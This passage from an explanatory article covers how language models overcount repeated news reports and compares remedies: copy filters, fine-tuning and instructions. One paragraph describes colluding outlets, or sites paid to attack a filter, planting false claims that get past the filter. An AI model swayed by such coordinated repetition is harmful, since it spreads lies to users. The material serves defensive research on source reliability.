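The first row makes the filter look better than it is, because the researchers had used the same detector to find the reprinted articles. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. They are also better than the results in the simulation, where the test only lowered phi4's acceptance of reworded lies to 41%. In the simulation, each copy escaped the test or was caught independently of the others. In reality, the copies that escaped were mostly rewrites of a few articles, so for most lies the test caught every copy.

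For each article, the judges read only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim. Every article about a claim contained the names from that claim, which made copies and independent reports more alike.

Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, a larger drop than phi4's. It had accepted many true claims only because several outlets repeated them, which was also why it accepted the false ones.

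Collusion, in which two outlets agree on a lie and write separate articles, defeated every version of the filter because it leaves no copied text and few shared details. A rule that required two chains accepted 99% of these lies. Twenty sites paid by a competitor to attack company X's filter could collude in the same way. Comparing outlets' mistakes across many subjects might expose those that often lie together, but Dong and colleagues' simulations suggest that it would seldom expose a small group that did so once.

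### Instructing or training the model

A developer could leave the copies in the prompt and try to change how the model responds to them. The easiest way is to warn the model to assess the sources and disregard repetition, but the warning that Schuster and colleagues tried didn't reliably remove the effect. It helped more when one user's table appeared twice than when two users each posted the same table.

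Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues made pairs of prompts in which two tables disagreed. One prompt showed each table once, and the other was identical except that one table appeared twice. They kept an unchanged copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and trained a second copy to reduce this loss:

loss = 0.2 × *D*(original, no repetition ‖ trained, no repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(original, no repetition ‖ trained, repetition)

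*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The first part keeps the trained model's answers to ordinary prompts close to the original's. The second part makes the trained model answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original would if the table appeared only once.

Suppose the original model gives a newspaper's version of a fact a probability of 70% when each table appears once. The trained model gives it 65% for the same prompt, but only 40% when the rival table appears twice. The two divergences are 0.006 and 0.184, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.006 + 0.8 × 0.184, or about 0.148. Nearly all of the loss comes from the effect of repetition, so training mainly corrects that effect.

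The researchers trained the model on tables about 12 invented people, things and places, with newspapers and private individuals as the sources. They then tested it on 361 others, with government agencies and social media users as the sources. Before training, repeating an unsourced table moved the model's choices by 45.9 percentage points when the other table came from a government agency. After training, it moved them by 9.55 points, which is 79.2% less. The trained model also had a prompt telling it to consider credibility, so the reduction can't be attributed to training alone. The model's preference for the agency when neither table was repeated fell from 29.6 points to 21.5.

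The training makes the model keep its original preferences, whether or not they are sensible. If Gemma preferred an unreliable newspaper before the training, it would still prefer it afterwards. The agreeing tables in these tests were identical, so the results don't show whether the trained model would give proper weight to a second source that had collected the information itself. Schuster and colleagues point out that simply deleting duplicates would have solved their test problem, and that they don't know whether the training would work on realistic documents.

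#### When counting each source once makes answers worse

Many reports share part of their origin. Shao and colleagues tested whether models should count such reports once, using a benchmark of their own where Bayes' rule gives exact probabilities. Each case has three reports from each of two sources about a statement that is either true or false. As before, each report is right 65% of the time, and the dependence δ runs from 0 (no shared errors) to 1 (all errors shared). The prompt gives the model these figures, the starting probability and the source of each report.

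In 2,976 cases, four commercial models estimated the probability that the statement was true, with and without an instruction to take each source's earliest report, "count it once" and ignore the rest.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose the starting probability that a filter is harmful is 50%, and δ is 0, so the reports' errors are unrelated. All three reports from source A call the filter harmful. Source B's first report calls it harmless, and its other two call it harmful. With five reports against the filter and one in its favour, the correct probability that it is harmful is 92%. But the instruction keeps only one report from each source, here one that calls the filter harmful and one that calls it harmless. These cancel out, leaving the probability at 50%.

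Shao and colleagues measured error as the squared distance from the exact probability. The table shows how much the instruction changed the average error, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Dependence δ | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.044 | +0.030 |
| 0.3 | about +0.023 | +0.007 |
| 0.6 | about +0.012 | −0.010 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.030 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two strongest models, had almost no error before they were given the instruction. They followed it exactly and reproduced all of its flaws. An added error of 0.044 is equivalent to every answer being off by 21 percentage points. At δ = 1, where the instruction is correct, it did no harm, but these models didn't need it.

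Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did need the instruction when reports were closely linked. At δ = 1, it counted three reports from one source as about 2.9 independent ones, and the instruction corrected this. When reports shared few errors, the instruction made Haiku discard more evidence than it had been overcounting.

The fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, improved by 0.014 with the instruction at δ = 0, where the instruction performs worst. Without it, Luna often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability. With it, Luna moved closer to the right answers, but it gave the rule's answer in only one of the 415 cases where following the rule would have changed the starting probability. A developer who checked only whether models followed the instruction would have ranked Luna last, although it was the only one of the four that the instruction helped at this level.

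Better wording might avoid some of the harm. Shao and colleagues calculate that using the majority of each source's reports instead of the first would cut the rule's error at δ = 0 from 0.045 to 0.019, but they haven't tested this on models. They did test a note explaining that copies add nothing but that separate reports from one source can add something. The note never raised a model's error by more than 0.0002, but it helped Haiku much less at δ = 1, lowering its error by 0.003.

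The strong models gave near-perfect answers only when the prompt included exact figures for the dependence, which no web search provides. With those figures, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both matched the exact probability in all 998 cases. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the probability in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435.

### What each remedy needs and costs

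| Remedy | What it needs in advance | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing mistakes | The same sources' answers to many questions | Time, because every pair of sources needs comparing |
| Removing near-copies | The text and date of each report | A few true claims, or more if the judge relies on repetition |
| Entity-novelty test | The earlier report, and software that finds names and figures | Possibly some corrections |
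| Fine-tuning | Access to the model's internal numbers | Part of the model's preference for some sources |
| Count-once instruction | Which reports share a source, and how many errors they share | Useful evidence, if the reports are partly independent |

Comparing mistakes becomes slow as the number of sources grows. The 877 bookstores form about 385,000 pairs, and the full method took three minutes, while a simple vote took a fifth of a second. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, made the comparison 100 to 1,000 times faster by looking first at the answers most likely to be wrong and skipping pairs of sources that share none of them. In their example, two sites deserve a closer look if they both name Atlantic City as the capital of New Jersey, but not if they both give the correct answer, Trenton. Their version can check thousands of sources in seconds on one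 server, but only if the data are already in tables.

The news filter doesn't need tables, but it does need the earlier report to be in the index. Without the local site's interview about the rash, the software can still link two reprints to each other, but it can't link two articles that each reworked the interview differently. Metales and colleagues suggest using the clues journalists rely on, such as agency credits, outlet ownership and publication time. These could also reveal some of the same-source articles that the entity-novelty test misses, but the researchers haven't built such a system.

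Fine-tuning is open only to people who can change the model. A company that rents a model through a programming interface often has to rely on filters and instructions.

Instructions are free to write, but a bad one can make a model's answers much worse, so Shao and colleagues recommend testing them on each model. If the developer doesn't know how closely the reports are linked, the test needs questions with known answers. The model answers each question with and without the instruction, and the developer compares the squared errors. Shao and colleagues' own tests cost between $0.43 for GPT-6 Luna and $80.06 for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer would have to repeat the test after any change to the model or the prompt. In one follow-up, Claude Haiku 5.5's exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998 when the prompt included a new sentence about the format of the answer.
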